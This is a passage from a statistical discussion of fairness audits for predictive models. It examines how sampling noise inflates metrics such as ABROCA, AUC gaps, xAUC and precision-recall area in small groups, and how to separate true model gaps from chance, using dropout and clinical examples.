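Gardner and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested five dropout models on 44 online courses. The weakest model, with an average AUC of 0.558, had the lowest average ABROCA, 0.018, while the others averaged between 0.028 and 0.035. Chance alone would have produced the highest value for the weakest model, so the ordering probably reflects real differences. The test data contained about 1.1 million students, an average of 25,000 per course. At that size, with groups and outcomes evenly split, the chance level is below 0.01. In a test set of 500 students, an ABROCA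 of 0.04 would not be unusual for a fair model.

Gardner and colleagues also report a statistically significant curved relationship between the percentage of men in a course and its ABROCA. In small courses, chance alone would produce a curved relationship, because the ABROCA expected by chance for a given number of students is lowest when the groups are equal in size.

### Borchers and Baker's simulations

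Borchers and Baker measured the chance level by simulation. They drew the negatives' values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives' values from the same distribution shifted upwards to give the intended AUC. The majority's AUC was always 0.8. They then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the cases, with this value as its only predictor, and computed ABROCA on the remaining 20%. They repeated each setting 1,000 times and reported the median and the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

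A logistic regression with one predictor ranks cases in the same order as the predictor, provided that its coefficient has the right sign. The ROC curves on the test data are then the same as the predictor's, so training makes almost no difference. When there is no true gap, any ABROCA in the simulation therefore comes from the measurement and not from a badly trained model.

In the first experiment, both groups had an AUC of 0.8, the groups were equal in size, and half of the cases were positive. The total sample ranged from 500 to 100,000 cases, so the test sets had 100 to 20,000. The table compares the results with the approximation. Borchers and Baker reported the difference between the mean and the median as a measure of skew, and adding it to the median gives the simulated mean.

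| Test cases | Median in the simulation | Mean in the simulation | Mean from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.031 |

The two methods agree well, given that the medians are rounded to two decimals. The approximation is somewhat high at 100 cases, as it was for the four students.

With 100 test cases, the lower 95% limit for ABROCA was 0.03. Borchers and Baker warn that a researcher might read this as 95% confidence that the true ABROCA is above 0.03, when it is actually zero. An interval for the AUC gap can include zero, which shows that a model may be fair, but a range of ABROCA values doesn't show this, however small the sample.

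Borchers and Baker cite test sets of over 1,000 cases, with balanced groups, as an example of a sufficient size. That seems optimistic for small differences, because their median at 1,000 cases was still 0.03, about as large as the averages Gardner and colleagues found for real models.

### How the skew changes

When there is no true gap, ABROCA's distribution has a long tail towards high values because errors at neighbouring points of a curve are correlated. For example, if a group's sample happens to include several dropouts who are hard to recognise, a long stretch of its curve is too low. If the errors were independent, they would average out over the graph, and ABROCA would be close to its mean in every sample. Because they are correlated, ABROCA behaves somewhat like the absolute value of a single normal error, which is usually small and occasionally large.

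In their second experiment, Borchers and Baker lowered the minority's AUC to 0.79, 0.75, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, creating true gaps of 0.01 to 0.3. As samples grew, ABROCA approached the true gap. In small samples, the upper tail of ABROCA's distribution was longest when the AUCs were equal and shortened as the gap grew. At a gap of 0.2 there was little or no skew, and at 0.3 the lower tail was longer. At a given sample size, the 95% range was about equally wide for every gap.

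Most of this comes from taking the absolute value of the distance between the curves. If the true curves are one standard deviation of sampling error apart at some false positive rate, the average measured distance is 1.17 standard deviations, which is 17% too high. At two standard deviations it is 2.02, less than 1% too high, because sampling error rarely reverses the order of the curves. ABROCA then behaves like an ordinary AUC gap, and errors can lower it as easily as raise it. The tail on the low side at a gap of 0.3 probably comes from the majority's AUC of 0.8, which can fall further than it can rise. Its largest errors therefore tend to be downward, and these shrink the gap.

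For the same reason, an auditor can't correct ABROCA by subtracting the chance level. If the curves truly lie two standard deviations apart, chance adds almost nothing to the measured distance, but the subtraction would remove 40% of that distance.

In the third experiment, Borchers and Baker independently set the share of one group and the share of positives to either 50% or 90%, and gave the minority an AUC of 0.8 or 0.6. When the true curves coincide, having 90% positives has the same effect as having 10%, because swapping the labels only mirrors both curves. With equal AUCs, either kind of imbalance lengthened the upper tail of the ABROCA distribution, and ABROCA was highest and most skewed when both were present. With AUCs of 0.8 and 0.6, imbalance mainly widened the distribution, which was flattest when groups and outcomes were both uneven.

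The paper gives inconsistent sizes for these samples, with a total of 3,000 observations in the methods section and 5,000 in the caption of the results figure. If both numbers are totals from before the split, the test set had either 600 or 1,000 cases. For 600 cases, the approximation gives a chance level of 0.040 with full balance and 0.11 with both imbalances. For 1,000 cases, the levels are 0.031 and 0.085. The ratio between the balanced and uneven settings is the same for both sizes, so the discrepancy changes the values but not the conclusion about imbalance.

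### No standard distribution fits

If ABROCA followed a known distribution when there was no true gap, an auditor could look up how unusual an observed value is. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) looked for such a distribution using 5,000 simulated values from a balanced setting and 5,000 from one where groups and outcomes were both split 90/10. The normal, t and F distributions fitted poorly. The Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use for skewed positive data, fitted best, but the simulated values still deviated significantly from it.

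With 5,000 values, even a trivial deviation can be statistically significant. The deviations from the Weibull distribution still matter, because they were largest at the extremes, and a test needs to place its cut-off at the upper extreme. Borchers therefore proposed a randomization test, which doesn't require the values to follow a named distribution.

The derivation suggests why standard errors and tests for ABROCA, which Gardner and colleagues left to future work, are hard to find. ABROCA is a sum of absolute errors that vary in size along the curve and are correlated with one another. Both the sizes and the correlations depend on the class counts and the shape of the true curves, so ABROCA's distribution changes from audit to audit. The usual normal approximations also require a smooth function, but the absolute value has a kink at zero. When the true curves coincide, their difference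 is at that kink for every false positive rate, so the standard errors and tests are hardest to derive for a fair model.

### Real crossings and random crossings

ABROCA provides information beyond the AUC gap only when the curves cross, but measured curves also cross by chance, most often when the true curves are close together. Borchers and Baker call this a conundrum because ABROCA is most useful in the same situations where chance inflates it most.

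The crossing curves sketched at the start had a true ABROCA of 0.067 and no AUC gap. In a balanced audit of 1,000 students, 0.067 is about twice the chance level, so the audit has a fair chance of detecting the difference. In the audit with ten minority dropouts, a model with identical curves for both groups typically gives 0.085, which is above the crossing curves' true value, so an ABROCA of 0.085 there could come from either model.

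A test can detect pronounced crossings in fairly small samples if the outcomes are balanced. Venkatraman and Begg's *A distribution-free procedure for comparing receiver operating characteristic curves* introduces a test of whether two curves from the same cases are identical at every point. In simulations, it performed about as well as a comparison of AUCs when the curves were parallel and had far more power when they crossed. Venkatraman's *A permutation test to compare receiver operating characteristic curves* extends the test to separate samples, as in a fairness audit. Like ABROCA, the test statistic sums absolute differences between the curves.

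Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021) show in *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* how easily people misread such a result. They simulated two crossing curves with true AUCs of 0.763 and 0.759, using 100 positives and 100 negatives. Venkatraman's test for a difference between the curves was significant in about 94% of 1,000 simulations. In 44% of all simulations, the test was significant and the curve with the lower true AUC had the higher measured one, so a researcher who took significance as proof that the curve with the higher measured AUC was better would have chosen the wrong curve.

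This is a common mistake. Gillibert and colleagues examined 46 published articles that had applied the test to real data, and 32 of them took a significant result as evidence that the measure with the higher observed AUC was truly better. An auditor could make the same mistake with ABROCA by finding that it is above its chance level and then naming the group with the lower AUC as the disadvantaged one. If the curves cross, that group may be worse off at some thresholds and better off at others, and its lower AUC may be due to chance.

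Looking at the plotted curves helps only if the sample is large enough to locate the crossings. For one model and one online business course, Gardner and colleagues marked four points where the curves for men and women met, and noted larger differences at lower thresholds. Curves that run close together can meet several times by chance, so crossings are weaker evidence than a wide separation over a long stretch. Borchers and Baker suggest studying how reliably crossings can be located, which their simulations did not cover.

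### What the simulations leave out

The main limitation of Borchers and Baker's simulations is their stated assumption that the true curves never cross. When scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a higher AUC means a higher curve at every false positive rate, so the true ABROCA equals the absolute difference between the true AUCs. Every crossing in the simulated data is therefore due to chance. The results show how large ABROCA gets for a fair model, but not how well it detects the kind of unfairness it was designed to catch.

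A small change to the score model would make the true ROC curves cross. Gneiting and Vogel's general formula allows the two classes' scores to have different spreads. Suppose the scores of dropouts and stayers have equal spread in the majority, but in the minority the dropouts' scores are spread twice as widely as the stayers'. This wider spread could arise if some of the minority's dropouts were very easy to recognise and others very hard. If both groups have an AUC of 0.8, the curves cross at a false positive rate of about 0.31, and the true ABROCA is about 0.07.

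The simulated cases were also independent of one another, with no missing data or selection effects. Many real audits include several records from the same student, which would raise the chance level. Borchers and Baker used a single split into training and test data, and they left out common techniques for handling imbalance, such as oversampling the minority. They also fixed the majority's AUC at 0.8, so their medians would be too low a benchmark for a weaker model and too high for a stronger one.

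## Do other fairness metrics escape the problem?

An auditor who distrusts the AUC gap and ABROCA has many alternatives. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025), a review of 41 studies, collected 62 fairness metrics. But the auditor still has to estimate each one from the same few people, so switching helps only if the new metric uses their data more efficiently or depends less on the rare class.

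### Simulations with equal error in both groups

Choi and colleagues simulated gaps in the AUC, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of positives that the model misses). The simulated model was always equally good for both groups, so every gap came from sampling. They used 1,000 or 10,000 cases in total, put between 10 and 4,000 of them in the smaller group, and set the prevalence in each group to 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They repeated each combination 100 times and reported the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gap.

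For the AUC, they drew the negatives' scores from a normal distribution and the positives' scores from the same distribution shifted upwards, which gave true AUCs from 0.6 to 0.9. The table shows results for a data set of 1,000 in which the smaller group has ten members.

| True AUC | Prevalence, smaller group | Prevalence, comparison group | 5th to 95th percentile of the AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
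| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | −0.232 to 0.286 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 40% | −0.601 to 0.416 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% | −0.388 to 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | −0.339 to 0.121 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 40% | −0.554 to 0.111 |

At 10% prevalence, the group of ten has one positive, so its AUC can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The comparison group's AUC stays close to 0.6 in the first row, so the gap must lie roughly between −0.6 and 0.4. The middle 90% of the estimates spans nearly all of that range. At 40% prevalence, the group has four positives and six negatives, and the middle 90% spans a range a little over half as wide.

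At an AUC of 0.9, the gap can fall to about −0.9 but can rise to only about 0.1, because no AUC can exceed 1. With these score distributions, the group's one positive outscores all nine negatives in about 61% of samples, which gives a gap of roughly +0.1. Small positive gaps are therefore more common than negative ones, although Choi and colleagues warn that a negative gap is likely here by chance. The gaps average zero, so some of the remaining samples must have large negative gaps. Almost all the large gaps are negative, and an auditor could easily report those as bias against the smaller group.

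The range stays wide when the outcome is rare only in the smaller group, but it is narrower when the outcome is rare only in the comparison group, because 10% of 990 people is still 99 positives. Some differences in the table are probably noise, though. Between the last two rows, only the comparison group's prevalence changes, from 10% to 40%. This makes that group's AUC slightly more precise, yet the lower limit of the range falls from −0.339 to −0.554. Chance could well explain the drop, because the 5th percentile of 100 results depends on about five samples, and an AUC based on one positive moves in steps of 0.11.

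For the two error rates, Choi and colleagues gave each case a true class and then flipped it with a fixed probability to get the model's prediction. With a flip probability of 0.1, 30% prevalence and a group of ten, the gap in the false positive rate ran from −0.115 to 0.188. The group has seven negatives, and the model wrongly flags none of them in 48% of samples, one in 37%, and two or more in 15%. The gap is about −0.10 with no false positives and about +0.19 with two, close to the reported limits.

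A worse model widened the range of the AUC, but did not consistently widen the range of the error rates. The variance of an error rate r is proportional to r(1 − r), which is largest at r = 0.5. The flip probabilities went from 0.1 to 0.9, so the spread of the error rates rises and then falls.

### Rates at a fixed threshold

If the threshold is fixed in advance, an error rate depends on only one class:

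SE(rate) = √[r(1 − r)/n]

Here n is the number of actual negatives for the false positive rate and the number of actual positives for the false negative rate. A group with few dropouts therefore has an imprecise false negative rate, and a group with few stayers has an imprecise false positive rate.

The table uses the earlier audit of 900 majority and 100 minority students, with a 10% dropout rate in each group. It assumes normally distributed scores, a true AUC of 0.8 in both groups, and a threshold that flags 20% of students who stayed and misses 36% of those who dropped out.

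| Measure | Minority students it uses | SE, minority | SE of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 90 stayers | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| False negative rate | 10 dropouts | 0.152 | 0.160 |
| Accuracy | all 100 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| AUC | all 100 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

The false negative rate has about twice the standard error of the AUC, but its true gaps also tend to be larger. Suppose the minority's true AUC is 0.7 and stayers score alike in both groups. The model then misses 54% of the minority's dropouts and 36% of the majority's. Both this gap of 0.18 and the AUC gap of 0.10 are about 1.1 times their standard errors, so switching measures would barely change the chance of noticing the problem.

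The false positive rate is more precise, but it doesn't measure whether the model misses the minority's dropouts. Accuracy barely reflects those misses, because nine tenths of the group are stayers. If the model missed all ten dropouts instead of the expected 36%, accuracy would fall by only about six percentage points.

Some audits combine the two rates using equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, measures departures from equalized odds by the larger of the two absolute gaps. It gives the effective sample size as the number of positives in the smaller group, which is right when positives are the rarer class. Like ABROCA, this measure ignores the sign of the gaps, so its average is above zero even for a fair model. In the audit above, that average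 would be about 0.13.

Choi and colleagues recommend using at least two metrics, partly because they found that having very few positives can inflate the gap in the false negative rate. With one positive, the rate can only be 0 or 1. A second metric can reveal a different kind of failure, but it does little to confirm the first if both depend on the same people. If several of the ten minority dropouts happen to be hard to recognise, the AUC and the false negative rate will both look poor. The false positive rate is calculated from those who stayed, so at a fixed threshold its sampling error is independent of the error in the false negative rate.

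### Jumps and undefined values

Rates from small groups also move in large steps. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, studied this effect in metrics computed from a confusion matrix, the table of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. A group of ten people has only 286 possible matrices, compared with 176,851 for a group of 100. When there are few possible matrices, adding one person can noticeably change the distribution of a metric, an effect Briscoe and colleagues call jaggedness.

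Suppose a university requires a false negative rate of at most 10% in every group, and the model's true rate is exactly 10% in each. In a group with nine dropouts, a single miss gives a rate of 11% and breaks the rule, which happens in 61% of samples. With ten dropouts, breaking the rule takes two misses, which happens in only 26% of samples. With 11 dropouts it still takes two, and the failure rate rises to 30%. Because the model's true rate is the same in all three groups, an auditor comparing them by whether they passed would mostly be comparing how many dropouts they have.

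Briscoe and colleagues call this bias from sample size, but they distinguish it from bias in the usual statistical sense. The false negative rate still averages 10% at all three sizes. The problem comes from comparing a fixed limit with an estimate that moves in steps.

Accuracy always has a value, but some metrics are undefined for certain confusion matrices because their formulas divide by zero. The true positive rate is undefined when a group has no positives, which is the case in 11 of the 286 possible matrices for ten people. That count understates how often the problem occurs, because the matrices aren't equally likely. At 10% prevalence, 35% of groups of ten have no positives.

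The number of undefined cases can depend on how someone writes the formula. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. In its original form, it is undefined whenever there are no true positives, which is the case for 66 of the 286 matrices. A simplified version is undefined only when everyone is a true negative, and gives zero for the rest of those matrices. Two audits of the same data could therefore leave out different groups if they use different versions of the formula.

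The AUC is also undefined when a group contains only one class. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each subgroup, and skipped resamples that contained only one class. For a group of ten with one positive, this would mean skipping about 35% of the resamples.

Briscoe and colleagues propose a correction and a test called MATCH, which measures how unusual a group's score would be if the group had the reference group's underlying rates. In their example, the reference accuracy is 75% and a group of 100 scores 80%, which is higher than about 90% of expected results. The test treats the reference rates as known, and Briscoe and colleagues leave the uncertainty in those rates to future work.

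The correction, cross-prior smoothing, adds a few imaginary people to the small group's confusion matrix:

smoothed count = observed count + λ × share of that cell in the reference group

Smoothing then scales the result back to the group's actual size. Suppose a group of ten has one dropout, whom the model missed, so its true positive rate is 0. In the majority, 10% of students drop out, and the model finds 64% of them. With λ = 10, smoothing adds ten imaginary students to the group, including one dropout who counts as 0.64 of a correct detection. The group now has two dropouts, so its smoothed rate is 0.64/2, or 0.32.

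Briscoe and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a set of risk scores from US courts, and on an income data set. They drew a million samples for every group size from 5 to 150 and compared each result with the value for the whole group. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error for all 15 metrics they tested. Values of λ from 5 to 20 worked well, while values of 40 or more tended to do worse than a value of 10. They advise using a reference group of at least 100 people.

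Even when smoothing reduces the error in a group's own rate, it can distort the gap between groups. The imaginary people behave like the reference group, so they pull the gap towards zero, most strongly in the smallest groups. This is a serious drawback in an audit meant to find differences. In the example, smoothing halves the observed gap of −0.64. If the group had no dropouts, its smoothed rate would equal the majority's and the gap would be exactly zero, although the data contain no evidence about how the model treats the group's dropouts.

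### Ranking one group against the other

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a threshold-free measure that compares people across groups. Their cross-group AUC, or xAUC, is the probability that a random positive from one group outscores a random negative from the other:

xAUC(a, b) = P(positive from group a scores above negative from group b)

An auditor estimates xAUC(a, b) by counting correctly ordered pairs, as for the AUC. Swapping the groups gives xAUC(b, a), and the difference between the two is the xAUC gap.

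The xAUC gap can reveal a shift in one group's scores, which within-group AUCs miss. Suppose the true AUC is 0.8 in both groups, but the model scores every minority student half a standard deviation too high. Minority dropouts then outscore majority stayers in 88% of pairs, while majority dropouts outscore minority stayers in only 69%. The AUC gap is zero, but the xAUC gap is about 0.20. If a university offers counselling to the highest-scoring students, this shift would move minority stayers ahead of some majority dropouts.

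Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in a model they trained on the COMPAS data, where a high score meant a low risk of reoffending. The within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which seems to favour Black defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outranked white reoffenders in only 60% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend outranked Black reoffenders in 81%. Based on the standard errors in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, the difference between these two cross-group rates (the xAUC gap) is about seven times its standard error, and the AUC gap is about 1.7 times its own.

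The xAUC gap was easier to detect there because it was larger, not because xAUC is less noisy. The noise in each xAUC depends on the number of positives in one group and the number of negatives in the other. In the audit with ten minority dropouts, one xAUC compares those ten with 810 majority stayers and has a standard error of 0.069. The other compares 90 majority dropouts with 90 minority stayers and has a standard error of 0.032. The standard error of their difference is 0.076, almost the same as the 0.077 for the AUC gap. Both gaps use the same four classes but pair them differently, so the ten dropouts limit the precision of both.

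A large xAUC gap also doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. When prevalence differs between groups, an accurate model usually gives higher scores to the group with the higher prevalence, including its negatives. Kallus and Zhou report that their COMPAS scores were well calibrated within each group, meaning the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. They note that calling the xAUC gap unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face similar risks of misranking in both groups, even when the groups' prevalences differ.

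Each ordered pair of groups has its own xAUC, so the number of values grows quickly with the number of groups, and ten groups have 90. Kallus and Zhou also define a balanced version that compares one group's positives with the negatives from all groups, so it needs only one value per group. The balanced version's standard error for the minority dropouts is still 0.069 because there are only ten of them.

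### Overall values that group values can't reproduce

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. The overall false negative rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's number of positives. Statisticians call measures with this property collapsible. If auditors know the overall value and the majority's value, they can work out the minority's.

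Kallus and Zhou prove that the overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group AUCs and the cross-group xAUCs, so the AUC is not collapsible. In the audit with a 900/100 split, 81% of dropout–stayer pairs lie within the majority, 18% cross the groups and only 1% lie within the minority. A model could therefore rank minority students at random without much effect on the overall AUC. Wang and colleagues similarly caution that in clinical prediction, strong overall discrimination does not guarantee that a model performs equitably across patient subgroups.

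The overall AUC can even be much higher than the AUC of every group. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 students, with 50 dropouts in the first and 10 in the second. A model scores everyone in the first group above everyone in the second, but ranks students at random within each group. Both groups have a true AUC of 0.5, yet the overall AUC is 0.74, because the group with higher scores has many more dropouts.

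As Choi and colleagues describe, researchers often compare a group's AUC with the overall population's. In this example, both groups would show a gap of −0.24, and the auditor might conclude that the model works poorly for each group relative to the whole. More data would not remove these gaps. Comparing the groups with each other would correctly give a gap of zero but would miss that the model is useless within both.

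### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the true positive rate. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under this curve was better than the AUC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source for the claim.

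McDermott and colleagues show how the two areas are related. Let t be the score of a random positive and π the prevalence. With unlimited data,

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here E means the average over all positives, and FPR(t) is the false positive rate at a threshold of t. The AUC weights all false positives equally. The precision-recall area divides by the share of people who score above t, so it gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. Both that share and the factor 1 − π depend on prevalence.

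Two groups can therefore have identical ROC curves and very different precision-recall areas. With normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.8, the precision-recall area is 0.36 at 10% prevalence, 0.53 at 20% and 0.80 at 50%. An auditor comparing a group at 10% with one at 20% would find a gap of 0.17 even with unlimited data.

Small samples also add error to the area under the precision-recall curve. A common estimate averages the precision at each positive's score. For a group with one positive, this is 1 divided by that person's rank. The only dropout in the earlier group of ten ranked third, so the estimate is 0.33. Moving the dropout up one place would raise it to 0.50 and the AUC from 0.78 to 0.89. Moving up two places would raise both to 1.

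The estimated area under the precision-recall curve is statistically biased upwards in small groups. If a model ranks ten students at random and one of them is a dropout, the estimate averages 0.29. With unlimited data it would be 0.10, the prevalence. A useless model would therefore appear to work better for a small group than for a large group with the same prevalence. Its estimated ROC AUC would average 0.5 in both groups.

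The measure can also affect which model a developer chooses. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the rankings most increased an overall measure. Both groups improved together when that measure was the AUC, but with the precision-recall area, the higher-prevalence group gained much more, and in one version of the experiment the other group's AUC fell.

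They also trained models on four real data sets and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the area under the precision-recall curve favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly as the difference in prevalence grew. The rank correlation was 0.905, though it came from only eight comparisons.

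## Does a small group get a worse model or only a worse measurement?

Suppose the university has records of 5,000 students, trains its dropout model on 4,000 of them and keeps the other 1,000 for the audit. The model learns from 360 majority dropouts but only 40 minority dropouts, so it may actually rank minority students less well. The auditor has only ten minority dropouts in the audit data, so a large gap may also appear by chance.

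One audit can't separate the two effects, because the measured gap is the model's true gap plus sampling error. The remedies differ because more test data would make the measurement more precise without improving the model, while more training data might improve the model but wouldn't make the measurement more precise.

### Uneven gender splits in 44 online courses

Gardner and colleagues' study of online courses shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. For each course, they trained five dropout models on all earlier sessions, with an average of 70,000 students, and tested them on the latest one. They plotted the ABROCA between men and women against the percentage of men in the course. ABROCA was higher in courses with a very high share of men and in those with less than about 45% men. A quadratic curve fitted the points better than a straight line (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵), and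 the overall p-value for the quadratic model was about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Gardner and colleagues wrote that models trained on highly imbalanced data may be especially prone to unequal performance, and that choosing another algorithm can't overcome this. They cautioned that their exploratory analysis doesn't permit causal conclusions.

Chance is a serious alternative explanation for the models' average ABROCA values, which range from 0.018 to 0.035. These values are well above the chance level for an average course of 25,000 test students if gender and outcome are evenly split. But most people who sign up for open online courses drop out, so the students who stay are the rare class. The paper doesn't give counts by gender and outcome for each course, so the table covers two cases, in which half or 5% of the students stay. The table uses an AUC of 0.7 because four of the five models averaged between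 0.65 and 0.72.

| Test students | Share of women | Share who stay | Students in the smallest class | Chance level of ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 50% | 50% | 6,250 | 0.007 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 5% | 625 | 0.016 |
| 25,000 | 20% | 5% | 250 | 0.021 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 5% | 125 | 0.037 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 5% | 50 | 0.046 |

If only 5% of students stayed, chance alone would give an average-sized course an ABROCA close to the lowest of the five models' averages, and a course of 5,000 students an ABROCA above all five. For the one neural network among the models, the 95% interval for the average ABROCA was 0.022 to 0.048, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 across courses. This is larger than the average, and ABROCA can't be negative, so a few courses with very high values must have pulled the average up. Having few stayers would produce such values, but so would a real difference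 in how the models treated men and women.

The shape of the curve is harder to explain by chance. If courses differed only in their gender split, the chance level would be about 25% higher in a course with 80% men than in one with an even split, but only 2% higher in one with 40% men. So chance could explain the rise among courses with more women only if those courses were also smaller or had fewer stayers.

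Having too few men in the training data also does not easily explain the results for the same courses. A course with 40% men and a training set of average size would provide data on 28,000 men. That should be plenty, especially since three of the five models used only seven activity counts. The subject of the course may matter more. Gardner and colleagues found that ABROCA also varied by subject area (p = 0.037) and much more clearly by individual course (p ≈ 10⁻⁸), and subjects differ in how many men and women they attract.

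The p-value for the curve is probably too small as well. The plot has 220 points, but the five models in each course were tested on the same students. If the women who stayed in one course happened to be hard to tell from those who dropped out, all five models could have a high ABROCA there. The regression's separate intercepts for each algorithm don't account for errors that the models share within a course. Gardner and colleagues were struck by how similar the curves were for all five models, which the shared test students would partly explain.

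Four counts from each course's test session would do much to settle the question: the men and women who stayed and the men and women who dropped out. Anyone could then calculate each course's chance level and see whether the curve remains after allowing for it. With the scores as well, a researcher could run Borchers's proposed randomization test on each course. The same counts from the training sessions would show which courses had few examples of one group.

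The sign of the AUC gap would also help distinguish the two explanations. If under-representation in training caused the gap, the models should rank women less accurately in courses dominated by men, and men less accurately in courses with more women. If chance caused it, either group could have the higher AUC. ABROCA discards the sign, so the published curve fits both explanations.

### Changing the training data but not the test data

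Researchers can isolate the effect of training by changing each group's share of the training data while testing every model on the same people. If the AUC for women then rises from one model to the next, the rise can't be due to a different sample of women in the test set. The total amount of training data also has to stay the same, because a larger total could improve the model for everyone.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, did this with chest X-rays and 14 diseases. They trained neural networks on sets of 48,568 images containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, with equal numbers of men and women for each disease, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. The AUC for each sex fell when that sex was missing from the training data. Averaged over all diseases, it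 was already significantly lower at a 25% share than at 50%. Raising the share from 50% to 100% did not significantly improve it further, so images of the other sex could replace half of a group's own images with little loss of AUC.

This is good evidence that under-representation can cause a true gap. A quarter of the training set is about 12,000 images, so even a group with thousands of examples can be under-represented if the model is complex enough. But a balanced training set doesn't guarantee equal performance. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on 0%, 50% and 100% women, using the same test set for all three and one image per patient. In one of its two data sets, men had the higher AUC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) even when the model had trained only on women. In the other, women had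 the higher AUC whatever the training mix.

Weng and colleagues then trained models on each data set and tested them on both. Large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only in tests on the first data set, whichever set the model had been trained on. The cause must therefore lie largely in the test images or their labels. They found signs that many images in the first data set were wrongly labeled "no finding", and such errors could lower the measured AUC of a good model.

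How much a group gains from its own training data depends on whether the predictors work differently for it. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two groups share the effects of all predictors but differ in their average outcome. Data from both groups help estimate the shared effects, but only a group's own data help estimate its average. An error in that average raises or lowers all the group's scores together, so it doesn't change the group's AUC. The AUC suffers when the predictors need different weights for each group. For instance, if majority students who stop posting in the course forum tend to drop out, but minority students mostly discuss the course elsewhere, a model trained mainly on the majority will rank minority students badly.

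Rolf and colleagues measured the benefit of a group's own data by fitting a curve to the results of many training runs:

error of group g ≈ σ²n_g⁻ᵖ + τ²n⁻ᵠ + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total number. The first term is the error that only the group's own data can reduce, the second is the error that data from any group can reduce, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. The other parameters come from the fit. When the error is 1 − AUC, the curve shows how the AUC depends on n_g and n.

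For skin cancer images, the fitted curve gives an AUC of 0.87 for patients aged 55 and over with 200 training images from that age group, and 0.93 with 4,092. Data from younger patients contributed almost nothing. For online courses, where the model predicted who would earn a certificate, increasing the number of students with at most a secondary education from 50 to 3,897 changes their AUC by less than 0.002. The AUC in that task was above 0.99 and had little room to improve, so this doesn't show that group shares are unimportant in education. Rolf and colleagues caution against reading too much into the individual parameters, since quite different values can fit the same data.

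Later experiments confirm that the benefit varies. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, adapted pre-trained image and text models using 11 group shares, from 0% to 100%, with nine runs each. On one set of chest X-rays, a model did equally well for older patients whether or not the adaptation data included any. For skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the adaptation data included none from that source.

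Alloula and colleagues tested whether the groups that benefit are those that were rare in the earlier training data, those for which the model initially did badly, or those with class imbalance. None of these common explanations consistently predicted the benefit. They propose that it depends on how differently the pre-trained model represents the two groups internally, and found that this difference correlated with the benefit. So we can't conclude that the model is worse for a group just because the group is small in the training data.

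The total amount of training data can also matter. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. They averaged over 50 random splits, which removes most of the sampling error. Their fitted curves suggest that a difference of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. One possible reason is that the model is too simple to fit both groups, so it tends to fit the larger group better however much data there is.

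In the same paper, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care for five ethnic groups. White patients, by far the largest group, didn't have the lowest error rate, and the smaller groups tended to have error rates near the extremes. Sampling error would also push small groups towards both ends of a ranking, so that pattern is weak evidence of how well the model had learned each group. The overall difference between the groups was statistically significant.

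### Training the same model again

Even with the same data, a neural network usually comes out slightly different each time someone trains it. Training starts from random weights and takes the cases in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. For the AUC gap, the error from retraining and the error from testing add up as variances:

Var(measured gap) = Var(true gap across retrained models) + average sampling variance of the test

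In the audit with ten minority dropouts, the standard error from testing is about 0.077 if scores are normally distributed. If the true gap also varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.03, the total is √(0.077² + 0.03²), or 0.083, so retraining adds little. With a hundred times as many test students, the standard error from testing would be 0.008 and the total 0.031, almost all of it from retraining.

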